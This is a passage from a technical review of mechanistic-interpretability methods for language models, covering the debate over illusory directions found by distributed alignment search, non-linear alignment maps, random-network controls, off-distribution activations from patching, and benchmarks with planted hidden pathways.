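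The same mechanism could explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at almost any layer of GPT-J, including layers where causal tracing did not locate them. Makelov and colleagues studied 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they trained a separate DAS direction in an MLP layer at the last token of the subject. Patching this direction often replaced one answer with the other, but patching only the part of it that affects the layer's output, or patching the whole layer, did not.

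Each of these patches has an equivalent weight edit. Let $u$ be the layer's activation for the Eiffel Tower and $u'$ its activation for the Colosseum. The patch changes the layer's output by $(v \cdot (u' - u))\, W v$. A rank-one edit, which replaces $W$ with $W + ab^\top$, changes the output on $u$ by $(b \cdot u)\, a$. The two changes are identical if

$$a = \big(v \cdot (u' - u)\big)\, W v \qquad \text{and} \qquad b \cdot u = 1$$

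Many vectors $b$ meet this condition. ROME, the rank-one method of Meng and colleagues, uses the one that should disturb the layer's other outputs least. Unlike the patch, the edit is permanent and applies at every token, but Makelov and colleagues found negligible differences in how well the two changed the answer.

In the toy network, the patch raised the output by 4, so $a = 4$. One possible choice is $b = (1, 0, 0)$, which changes the output weights from $(0, 2, 1)$ to $(4, 2, 1)$. An input of 1 now gives $4 + 0 + 1 = 5$. The edit connects the first unit to the output, where its weight was previously 0. It also makes an input of 2 give 10, the kind of side effect that ROME is designed to limit.

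Makelov and colleagues also did the reverse, approximating actual ROME edits with interventions on a single direction. These interventions closely matched the edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When the researchers removed the ignored part of the direction, the score that Hase and colleagues had used for edits fell below 0.001. Edits in these layers therefore seem to rely on differences between subjects that the unedited layer discards.

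Such an edit can work on a layer that does not store the fact, as long as the layer's activations identify the subject and its output reaches the later layers. Makelov and colleagues note that opening a new pathway is not a flaw in an edit, since editing is supposed to change the model. They did not test whether related facts changed accordingly.

### Ignored parts are normal

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, first object to the test itself. They argue that there is no reason to expect the differences that inputs produce in a network's activations to avoid the dimensions that the next step ignores, so even a direction that faithfully carries information will usually have a component in those dimensions.

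They show this with the toy network. Its third unit, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the genuine carrier, has the direction $(0, 0, 1)$. The output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so this direction splits into an ignored part $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$ and a connected part $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, patching the whole direction raises the output by 4, while patching with the connected part raises it by only 0.8, to 1.8. The genuine direction therefore also fails the test, because it keeps only 20% of its effect.

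However, the 20% comes from using the connected part at its original length of 0.45, when the patching formula assumes a vector of length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the genuine direction look better. The vector becomes $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, and patching it gives the state $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that Makelov and colleagues do this rescaling, but wrongly say that it makes the genuine direction look even worse.

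| Direction in the toy network | Effect kept, connected part as it is | Effect kept, rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Third unit ("genuine") | 20% | 100% |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ ("illusory") | 40% | 100% |

Neither version of the test classifies both directions correctly. The toy network has a single output, so its row space is one-dimensional, and the connected parts of the two directions are the same vector after rescaling. In GPT-2 small, the row space of an MLP layer has 768 dimensions, so the test can compare connected parts that differ by more than scale.

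With rescaling, a large ignored part does not in itself make a direction fail. Suppose the prompts differ exactly along $v$, so that $\Delta = s v$ for some number $s$. Patching $v$ changes the output by $s W v_r$. Patching the rescaled connected part gives

$$\left(\frac{v_r}{|v_r|} \cdot s v\right) W \frac{v_r}{|v_r|} = s\, W v_r$$

because $v_r \cdot v = |v_r|^2$. The direction keeps its whole effect however large its ignored part is.

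The direction in MLP layer 8 kept only 29% of its effect (13.5/46.7). Its connected part has a length of about 0.75. If the later layers respond roughly in proportion to the size of the change, the connected part supplied about $0.29 \times 0.75^2$, or 16%, of the difference that the patch transferred. If the prompts had differed exactly along the direction, that share would have been $0.75^2$, or 56%.

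Wu and colleagues are right that having an ignored part proves nothing about whether the model uses a direction. The evidence in the IOI experiment is that the ignored part supplied far more than its share. Even this is not conclusive, because prompts usually differ in several ways. An unrelated difference can cancel out along $v$ as a whole but not along its connected part, so a direction that the model does use could fail the test.

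### Which measure counts as success?

Wu and colleagues also argue that the IOI experiment leaves nothing to explain, because DAS failed to find any relevant structure. Patching the DAS direction changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 small gets about 91.6% of these prompts right. In their own study of the language model Alpaca, DAS reached an IIA of around 85% even on unfamiliar kinds of input.

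They think the FLDD makes the result look more impressive than it is. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the FLDD is about 50%, yet the behaviour has hardly changed. This is a fair warning about ratios, but the IOI prompts started far from a tie, with an average logit difference of about 3.3. A decrease of 46.7% would leave about 1.8, reducing the odds for the right name from about 27:1 to about 6:1.

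Makelov and colleagues defend the FLDD by arguing that circuits distribute a computation over several components. Four heads write the position signal and three other heads are its main readers, so a single component can matter a good deal even if it cannot change the answer alone.

The IOI experiments that Wu and colleagues ran for their reply support this defence. They trained one-dimensional DAS directions for the same name-position variable at different places in GPT-2 small. Individual tokens before the last one carried hardly any information about this variable, so the table covers only the last token.

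| Where they patched | IIA |
|---|---|
| Residual stream entering layer 8 | about 11% |
| Attention output of layer 8 | about 48% |
| Residual stream leaving layer 8 | about 69% |
| Hidden neurons of MLP layer 8 | about 4% |
| Input or output of any MLP layer | about 0% |
| Any single head in layer 8 | about 0% |
| Heads 8.6 and 8.10 together | below 20% |

These results agree well with the published circuit. The signal emerges mainly from the attention heads of layer 8, and leaving out S-inhibition head 8.6 or 8.10 caused the largest drops in IIA. Wu and colleagues then searched for the correct name and found that it emerges from layer 9 onwards. Leaving out name mover head 9.9 lowered the score most, but reaching roughly the best score took up to 11 heads.

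But head 8.6 scored 0% by itself, so judged by IIA alone it looks no more relevant than an MLP layer. Yet in the noising experiments of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, removing it lowered the logit difference more than removing any other head. A low IIA is therefore weak evidence that a component carries nothing. Still, a researcher who insisted on a high IIA would not have claimed that MLP layer 8 carries the position signal, and both sides believe that this layer carries hardly any of it.

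The fact-recall experiment does not have this problem, because its directions often changed the answer. Wu and colleagues object instead that Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce one particular answer and would probably not work for other facts. This is a strong objection to treating the directions as evidence about how GPT-2 XL represents facts in general, but a weaker one to the argument about editing, because a ROME edit also targets a single fact.

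Makelov, Lange and colleagues accept part of this point in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024), the conference version of the original paper. They say the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. They still call it an illusion, although their co-authors include Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS and also signed the reply.

### Does the layer do nothing, or two things that cancel?

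Even if a direction clearly fails the test, there are still two ways to describe the layer. Patching $(n + d)/\sqrt{2}$ and patching $(n - d)/\sqrt{2}$ push the output equally far in opposite directions. One could therefore say that MLP layer 8 carries the position signal twice, with opposite signs, and that patching one direction separates the two copies. Makelov and colleagues concede that patching the whole layer cannot rule out this description.

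In the toy network, the choice between the two descriptions depends on the coordinates. Makelov and colleagues rotate its hidden layer so that $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ becomes one of the axes. In the new coordinates, this "illusory" direction carries the input and affects the output. One of the other two axes varies but has no effect, while the third is always zero, though it would have an effect if it varied. Wu and colleagues choose a different rotation, in which the three units contribute $x$, $-x$ and $x$ to the output. They conclude that the network copies its input in two ways and that both descriptions are correct. Researchers who found such a case in a real model would regard it as interesting latent structure.

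Makelov and colleagues reply that the toy network is special because all its units belong to one layer. In GPT-2 small, a similar rotation would have to mix the neurons of MLP layer 8 with the residual stream that bypasses them. The researchers prefer not to mix components, since attention heads and MLP layers tend to do different kinds of work. This preference is reasonable but not mathematically necessary.

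The better argument is that DAS found an even stronger direction in random weights, where training cannot have built a mechanism. Finding a direction in the trained layer is therefore no evidence that the layer learned to carry the signal.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain the cancellation more generally. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching directions at right angles add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. If that approximation holds for MLP layer 8, the rest of the layer contributes about −55 percentage points, which brings the effect down from 46.7% for the DAS direction alone to −8% for the whole layer.

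They argue that such a negative remainder need not come from a separate mechanism. Suppose two prompts differ by 1 along the first of two dimensions, and the output depends only on the second. Patching the whole activation has no effect. Patching the direction halfway between the dimensions has an effect of 0.5, because it moves the activation along the second dimension. Patching the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.5, because it moves the activation equally far the opposite way along the second dimension. The two effects cancel, although the network has no mechanism that opposes the first effect.

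### When no dimension is ignored

Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream, where they found a direction for the name position that passed their checks. At a given token, everything earlier layers have written passes through the residual stream, so no signal at that token can bypass the patch. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) is among the later papers that follow this advice, and it chooses its subspaces for their independence from one another rather than for the size of their effect.

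The problem can also occur in the residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models. At 16,489 of them, patching the direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole residual stream at the same place. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of patching the whole residual stream instead of to make the effect as large as possible.

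The test for ignored parts is of little use in the middle of a model, where the residual stream generally has no dimensions that all later components ignore. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a direction can be misleading even without such dimensions. They describe a model in which one direction separates masculine from feminine subjects and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. The model may use both directions, but not together. A search can still combine them, so that patching the subject's gender changes "is" to "are". They regard the illusion of Makelov and colleagues as a special case in which the model ignores the first direction.

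Sutter and colleagues also found an example that a researcher could easily have believed. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, so a researcher might expect it to represent whether to carry a one. Ordinary DAS found no reliable direction for the carry. A slightly more flexible version, which can also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates, found one that changed the tens digit as predicted. But the coordinate that separated the prompts was at right angles to the one that changed the answer.

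When Sutter and colleagues deleted both dimensions, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting two random dimensions. They call this strong evidence, but not proof, that the model hardly relies on the subspace even though it can control the answer, because other components might have compensated for the deletion. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) avoids that uncertainty by planting hidden pathways in models. On one task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes used those pathways.

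## Do optimised directions agree with directions found by other means?

DAS trains a direction to change the model's output, so a change in the output is weak evidence that the model normally uses that direction. Researchers can also choose a direction without optimising the output, and only then patch it to see what happens. Common choices are:

- the difference of class means, which is the average activation on prompts that have a feature minus the average on prompts that lack it
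- the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most
- the weights of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the feature from the activations
- the gradient of a known head's attention, the direction in which a small change would shift that attention most

Class means, principal components and probes show how activations vary, but not whether that variation affects any later component. Gradients can find directions that would affect a later component even if activations never vary along them. In the illusion described by Makelov and colleagues, a probe could find the ignored direction and a gradient could find the dormant one, but patching either alone would do nothing. None of these methods selects a direction for having both properties, so if patching the direction does change the answer, that is real evidence that it has both. When a DAS direction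 works on new prompts, this shows only that patching it can control the output.

### The name-position signal in the residual stream

Makelov and colleagues compared the two approaches on the signal that encodes which name position to avoid in the IOI task. They looked at GPT-2 small's residual stream at the last token after layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads that write the signal and the name movers that read it.

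For the gradient direction, they took each name mover's attention score on "John" minus its score on "Mary", and computed how this difference changes with the residual stream. They then averaged over many prompts and the three heads. A gradient normally describes small changes only, but attention scores are almost a linear function of the residual stream here, because the LayerNorm scaling factor $\sigma$ varies little between prompts. If $\sigma$ is constant, the gradient for one head is

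$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\, W_Q^\top (k_{\text{John}} - k_{\text{Mary}})$$

up to a constant, where $W_Q$ is the head's query matrix and each $k$ is the key at that name. The DAS direction came from training on the model's answers alone, with no reference to the name movers.

Since later components together read every dimension of the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues split each direction into the part the name movers' queries read (192 of the 768 dimensions) and the part those queries do not read. An FLDD above 100% means that, on average, the model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

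| What they patched | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its part that they ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Its part that the name movers read | 106.5% | 40.6% |
| Its part that they ignore | 2.2% | 0.0% |

The DAS direction keeps 91% of its effect when its ignored part is removed, while the misleading direction in MLP layer 8 keeps 29%. The gradient direction keeps 95%, but this is not very informative, because the formula above places it almost entirely within the dimensions that the name movers read.

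The two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.78, where 1 means identical and random directions would score around 0.03. This similarity is not conclusive, because a gradient could find a dormant direction, and an equal mix of that direction and an ignored one would have a similarity of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, with it. The gradient direction also works by itself, which is stronger evidence because a dormant direction would not. Makelov and colleagues also found that prompts with different name orders separate clearly along both directions.

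Of all the heads and MLP layers, only the S-inhibition heads wrote different amounts along the DAS direction at the last token for the two name orders, as the published circuit predicts. Patching the misleading direction in MLP layer 8 pushes the residual stream along the DAS direction, although the layer hardly writes the signal there on normal prompts. The result also held for a 100-dimensional DAS subspace, whose FLDD was 190%, and 200% after splitting its basis vectors into read and ignored parts.

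The directions agree only partly, since a similarity of 0.78 leaves them 39 degrees apart. The DAS direction also has a larger effect than both the gradient direction and the whole residual stream. Makelov and colleagues suggest that it also reaches other heads, such as the backup name movers, which the gradient leaves out. That could explain why it has a larger effect than the gradient direction, but not why it has a larger effect than patching the whole stream, which reaches those heads too. The larger effect may instead come from training for the largest possible effect, as in Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments. The DAS direction is therefore good evidence of where the signal is, but it probably overstates the signal's strength.

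This comparison relied on knowing which heads read the signal, which is unknown for most features. The benchmark MIB compares methods by how well they locate causal variables, the intermediate quantities in a hypothesised algorithm. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild activations from a small number of active features, without being given the task. DAS has an advantage on this benchmark because it is trained on the variable in question, and because its training objective is close to the benchmark's score, which measures whether patches change the answer as predicted.

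### Maps that can align anything

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the search is allowed more than a rotation. Their target was causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effect as matching interventions on the network. Finding the matching interventions takes an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that expresses activations in new coordinates. The patch is then

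$$h_{\text{patched}} = \phi^{-1}\big(P\,\phi(h') + (I - P)\,\phi(h)\big)$$

where $P$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable. Ordinary DAS is the case $\phi(h) = Rh$, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require $\phi$ to be linear.

Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, under fairly weak assumptions. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. They also assume that, at every layer, some activation leads to each answer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

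The construction works like a lookup table. Since no two inputs share an activation, $\phi$ can identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's variable, and store the result in one coordinate and everything else in the others. After the swap, $\phi^{-1}$ looks up the new combination and returns an activation from which the network produces the required answer. The map itself carries out the algorithm, so the match is no evidence of how the network solves the task.

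The proof shows only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find useful ones by using reversible neural networks as $\phi$. In their first task, a three-layer network receives four vectors, grouped into a first and a last pair, and decides whether both pairs match or neither does. Non-linear maps gave nearly perfect scores in every layer. With linear maps, the variables for the two matches became much harder to find in the third layer, which, taken alone, would suggest that the network stops keeping them separate there. On an untrained network, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% on this yes-or-no task.

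The accuracy of these maps stayed around 50% for an algorithm that simply stores the first vector. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it could not get above 55% even on its training data. The map could memorise a small set but probably lacked the capacity for the general lookup table.

They also ran the IOI task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using an algorithm with a single variable for the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network can do the task. The 410-million-parameter model only began to do the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly at every stage, including before training.

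### What a linear map rules out

A linear map cannot act as a lookup table, because patching one direction can only transfer a difference that already exists along that direction, and it moves every activation along the same line. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear maps' score rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to 100% only after full training.

But linear maps can still have many free parameters. Sutter and colleagues swapped half of the model's 1,024 dimensions at once. Choosing a 512-dimensional subspace means setting $512 \times 512 = 262{,}144$ free parameters, compared with 1,023 for a single direction. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that even a linear map may partly learn the task itself. Even a single direction can combine an ignored direction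 with a dormant one, as happened in MLP layer 8.

A linear search also assumes that the network stores variables linearly. If the network stores a variable in a non-linear form, the search may miss it, and the low score will look like evidence that the variable is absent. More flexible maps might find the variable, but they might also create it, as may have happened with the carry direction in *Parasite Features*. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They lean towards the linear account of IOI because the linear scores follow the model's performance, but admit they cannot formally justify this preference.

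### New names and random networks

Testing a map on new material can reveal whether it has memorised its data. In the main IOI experiment, the test sentences were new but used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did fairly well.

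This check is useful, but the misleading direction in MLP layer 8 had already passed it, because a dormant pathway can work just as well for one name as for another.

Another check is to run the whole search on a network that cannot contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon pictures of people in an MRI scanner, and standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotional content. The paper proposes repeating an interpretability method on $B$ randomised versions of the network. If $T$ is the score on the real network and $T_b$ the score on the $b$-th random one, the p-value is

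$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, provided the real network beats them all.

The paper applied this test to linear probes, with 100 randomised models for each feature. BERT is an early transformer language model from Google.

| Feature | Model | Result against randomised models |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | No layer significantly better |
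| Part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | Final layers clearly better |

Probes on every BERT layer predicted sentiment much better than random guessing. Much of what a probe finds is already present in the vectors for individual words, and remains after those vectors pass through random layers. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates, and about 38% after passing through random layers. A probe that beats chance may therefore have found something that the layers did not compute.

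Controls that randomise different weights test different things. The location experiment kept the trained word vectors, so it tested what the later layers add. Makelov and colleagues randomised only the MLP layer under study, which revealed the illusion that tests with new names had not.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar. A trained network can beat its random versions because training has organised its activations, even if the patch works through a pathway the network does not use. A high IIA for one algorithm also does not rule out a high IIA for an incompatible one. The direction in the residual stream has better support because the gradient and the record of which heads write to it do not depend on DAS changing the answer.

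## When do off-distribution activations mislead?

A network produces some output for any activation an experimenter puts into it, including activations that no normal input would cause. Gaussian noise caused such activations in the IOI circuit, where it split the name movers' attention. Patching along the misleading direction in MLP layer 8 also caused them, by moving the activation along a dormant direction. But many patches that push activations outside their normal range probably don't mislead, so researchers need to know which ones undermine a result.

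### How normal activations combine into an abnormal one

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain the problem with a circle. Suppose a component has two neurons, and all its normal activations lie within a circle of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. One prompt gives the activation $c + (r, 0)$, at the right edge, and another gives $c + (0, r)$, at the top. An experimenter who takes the first neuron's value from the first prompt and the second neuron's value from the second prompt gets $c + (r, r)$. Its distance from the centre is

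$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt{2}\, r \approx 1.41\, r$$

so it lies well outside the circle, although each of its two values is normal.

They prove that mixing coordinates is safe only if every value of one coordinate can occur together with every value of the others. If the normal activations form a convex shape, that shape has to be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Real neurons tend to vary together, which rules out some combinations. DAS mixes coordinates in the same way after a rotation. Replacing a head's whole output avoids the problem within that head, but the residual stream then adds this output to others that come from a different prompt. Averaging can also produce an activation that never normally occurs. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that if the activations lie on the circle itself, their mean is at the centre, where there are no normal activations.

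Grant and colleagues then measured how far three common methods move activations in practice. They tested two on Llama-3-8B-Instruct: mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions, and replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions. They tested the third, a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace, on another Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set would have to move to match the other set. For all three methods, patched activations were further from normal ones than two samples of normal activations were from each other.

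*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports how far sparse autoencoder reconstructions are from real activations, using the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets. In a small Llama model, the distance was 1.99, compared with 0.22 between two samples of real activations. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 6.91 and 2.60. The reconstructions are therefore unusual, but these distances don't measure whether later layers react to the unusual part.

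### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure from normal activations harmless if it has no effect on what the rest of the network computes. For example, suppose the next step multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$. A change $v$ with $Wv = 0$ is harmless because $W(h + v) = Wh$. More generally, $v$ is harmless if $\psi(h + v) = \psi(h)$ for all the normal activations $h$ in question, where $\psi$ is everything the network computes after the patch.

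Later layers may also correct some abnormal activations. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones into Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. Real activations usually grow moderately in length from layer to layer, but the artificial ones often shrank. After several more layers, their growth approached the normal rate, which suggests that the model had moved them towards normal regions. This correction could make some patches harmless, but a corrected activation may end up in a region with a different meaning. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving one token's activation into the region associated with refusals was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

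A divergence is pernicious, in the terms of Grant and colleagues, if it affects the output through a hidden pathway, meaning neurons, directions or larger subcircuits that are inactive on normal inputs of the relevant kind. They illustrate this with a small network that reads four numbers, $h_1$ to $h_4$, through three units:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\ u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)\\ u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \end{aligned}$$

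The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units is positive. Each class has two normal activations. Subtracting the B average from the A average gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding this vector to a B activation should turn it into an A.

| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
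| B1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch works both times, so a researcher who looked only at the answers would count both as successes. But with B2 the patch activates the first unit, which also responds to A1, while with B1 it activates only the third unit, which is inactive on all normal inputs.

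When Grant and colleagues move the patched B1 activation to the nearest point between A1 and A2, the third unit becomes inactive and the network no longer answers A. They take this as confirmation that the patch worked only because it left the normal range. But the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of A1 and A2, so the result shows that the network may not assign a point to class A even when it lies between two normal activations of that class.

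A patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts, so an experiment that never varied the context would miss them. In an extended version of the network, the third unit and a context signal also contribute to a class C. At a context signal of 0.8, the patched B1 activation produces C instead of A, although that signal is too weak to produce C without the patch.

Whether a divergence misleads also depends on the claim. The patch on B1 is good evidence that adding this vector can make the network answer A, but poor evidence that the network normally recognises A this way. Even a change that doesn't affect the next matrix's output can alter the individual products of weights and activations, so it could mislead someone studying those products.

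### Keeping patched activations close to normal ones

Grant and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by adding a penalty to DAS. When a patch is supposed to give one variable a new value and leave the others alone, they look for normal inputs that already have that combination of values. They average the activations on those inputs to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$, and penalise the distance between the target and the patched activation:

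$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert h_{\text{patched}} - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(h_{\text{patched}}, h_{\text{CL}})$$

Training then minimises the usual DAS loss plus a multiple of this penalty. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small multiple reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

One experiment, on an artificial task with ten classes, compared DAS trained only on the output with DAS trained only on a version of the penalty restricted to the relevant dimensions. The penalty reduced the earth mover's distance along those dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99% with both objectives. The subspaces trained with the penalty also worked better on classes not used in training. Across 30 training runs, divergence explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on those classes, but the runs also differed in their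 training objective, so divergence may not have caused the differences in accuracy.

The method uses the researcher's own hypothesis about the variables to find normal inputs with the right combination of values. Its target is an average, which might not be a normal activation itself. The penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, so Grant and colleagues say that it lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

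Other researchers correct activations after an intervention or move them along a different path through activation space. Luo and colleagues trained a generative model on a billion activations and used it to move steered activations back towards normal ones, which made the text more fluent at the same steering strength. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used questions such as "Which day comes four days after Monday?" Moving activations in a straight line produced outputs far from the model's normal behaviour, whereas moving them along a surface fitted to normal activations did not. More natural outputs are useful for steering, but they do not show that an intervention used the model's usual mechanism.

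### Pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches use a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen, in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), therefore added such pathways to four trained models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations.

The experiments used two tasks. In the agreement task, "The keys near the cabinet" should lead to "are", not "is". In the gender task, "The king from Paris said that" should lead to "he", not "she". An intervention on one prompt in a pair succeeds if the model gives the other prompt's answer.

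Each planted unit reads the input $x$ of a later MLP layer at the last token and computes

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b)$$

where $u$ is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ slightly above the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on any of their prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, but an intervention can push the activation past the threshold. Half the units in each configuration read directions along which normal activations vary a lot, so a patch can trigger them by overshooting. The other half read directions along which activations hardly vary.

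The pathways came in four kinds. "Silent" pathways are new units that write directly to the output. "Hijack" pathways drive one existing neuron outside its usual range, and "distributed" pathways drive 64 neurons outside theirs. "In-range" pathways drive 128 neurons but keep each one within its usual range, so only the combination of values is abnormal.

To find out whether a success depended on a pathway, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off and repeated the intervention. If the answer changed back, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success. The interventions included full patches, DAS, and mean-difference patches. They enlarged some DAS patches to as much as four times their normal size and some mean-difference patches to as much as five times, so the benchmark includes more extreme interventions than most studies use.

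### Distance at the patched site

A patched activation that lies far from all normal ones is an obvious warning sign. Liu and Chen scored such signs by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random patch that succeeds through the wrong mechanism gets a higher warning score than a random patch that succeeds genuinely. Guessing would give 0.5, and a lower value means that the genuine successes tend to get the higher warning scores.

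Liu and Chen measured the distance to the nearest normal activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest ones. Both measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the gender task, and the best score from either measure on any task was 0.62. Wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to normal activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that with a planted pathway, a small, ordinary-looking shift can change the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

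The poor scores apply only to successful interventions. With failed interventions included, the distance to the fitted surface scored 0.53 to 0.84 at detecting interventions in which the pathways supplied most of the preference for the model's answer. But researchers usually base their claims on successes, where the measure is least useful.

Two other measures at the patched site gave inconsistent results. The Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal activations vary little, scored between 0.28 and 0.82. An algorithm by Grant and colleagues isolates the abnormal part of a patched activation, adds it to normal activations, and checks whether the output changes. It scored between 0.23 and 0.87.

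*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses the Mahalanobis distance to flag off-distribution patches. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if the patch has at least 10% of the original effect, and harmless otherwise. This rule would label any genuine mechanism pernicious if its patch were flagged, because patching a genuine mechanism should have a large effect. The default cutoff of 2 also looks too low. For normal activations, the squared distance equals the number of dimensions on average, so a typical distance in 64 dimensions is about 8. Unless the library rescales the distance, it would flag nearly every patch.

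### Looking at what later neurons do

Liu and Chen got better results by testing the layers after the patch. For each later MLP neuron, they recorded its usual range at the last token on normal prompts with the same answer. They then repeated the patched run while clamping every neuron to its range, so that a value above or below the range moved to the nearest limit. If $LD$ is the logit difference after the patch and $LD_{\text{clamped}}$ the difference with clamping, the score is

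$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \operatorname{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median } |LD| \text{ on normal prompts}}$$

Suppose a patch gives a difference of 4 and clamping reduces it to 1. If the normal median is 3, the hidden-pathway contribution (HPC) score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1, which means the abnormal activity supplied as much preference for the answer as the model typically has. Harmless divergence doesn't change what later neurons do, so its score is 0.

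The table gives AUROC among successful interventions. "Visible" pathways are the silent, hijack and distributed kinds, in which individual units leave their usual range.

| Model and task | Distance to fitted surface, visible | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
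| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
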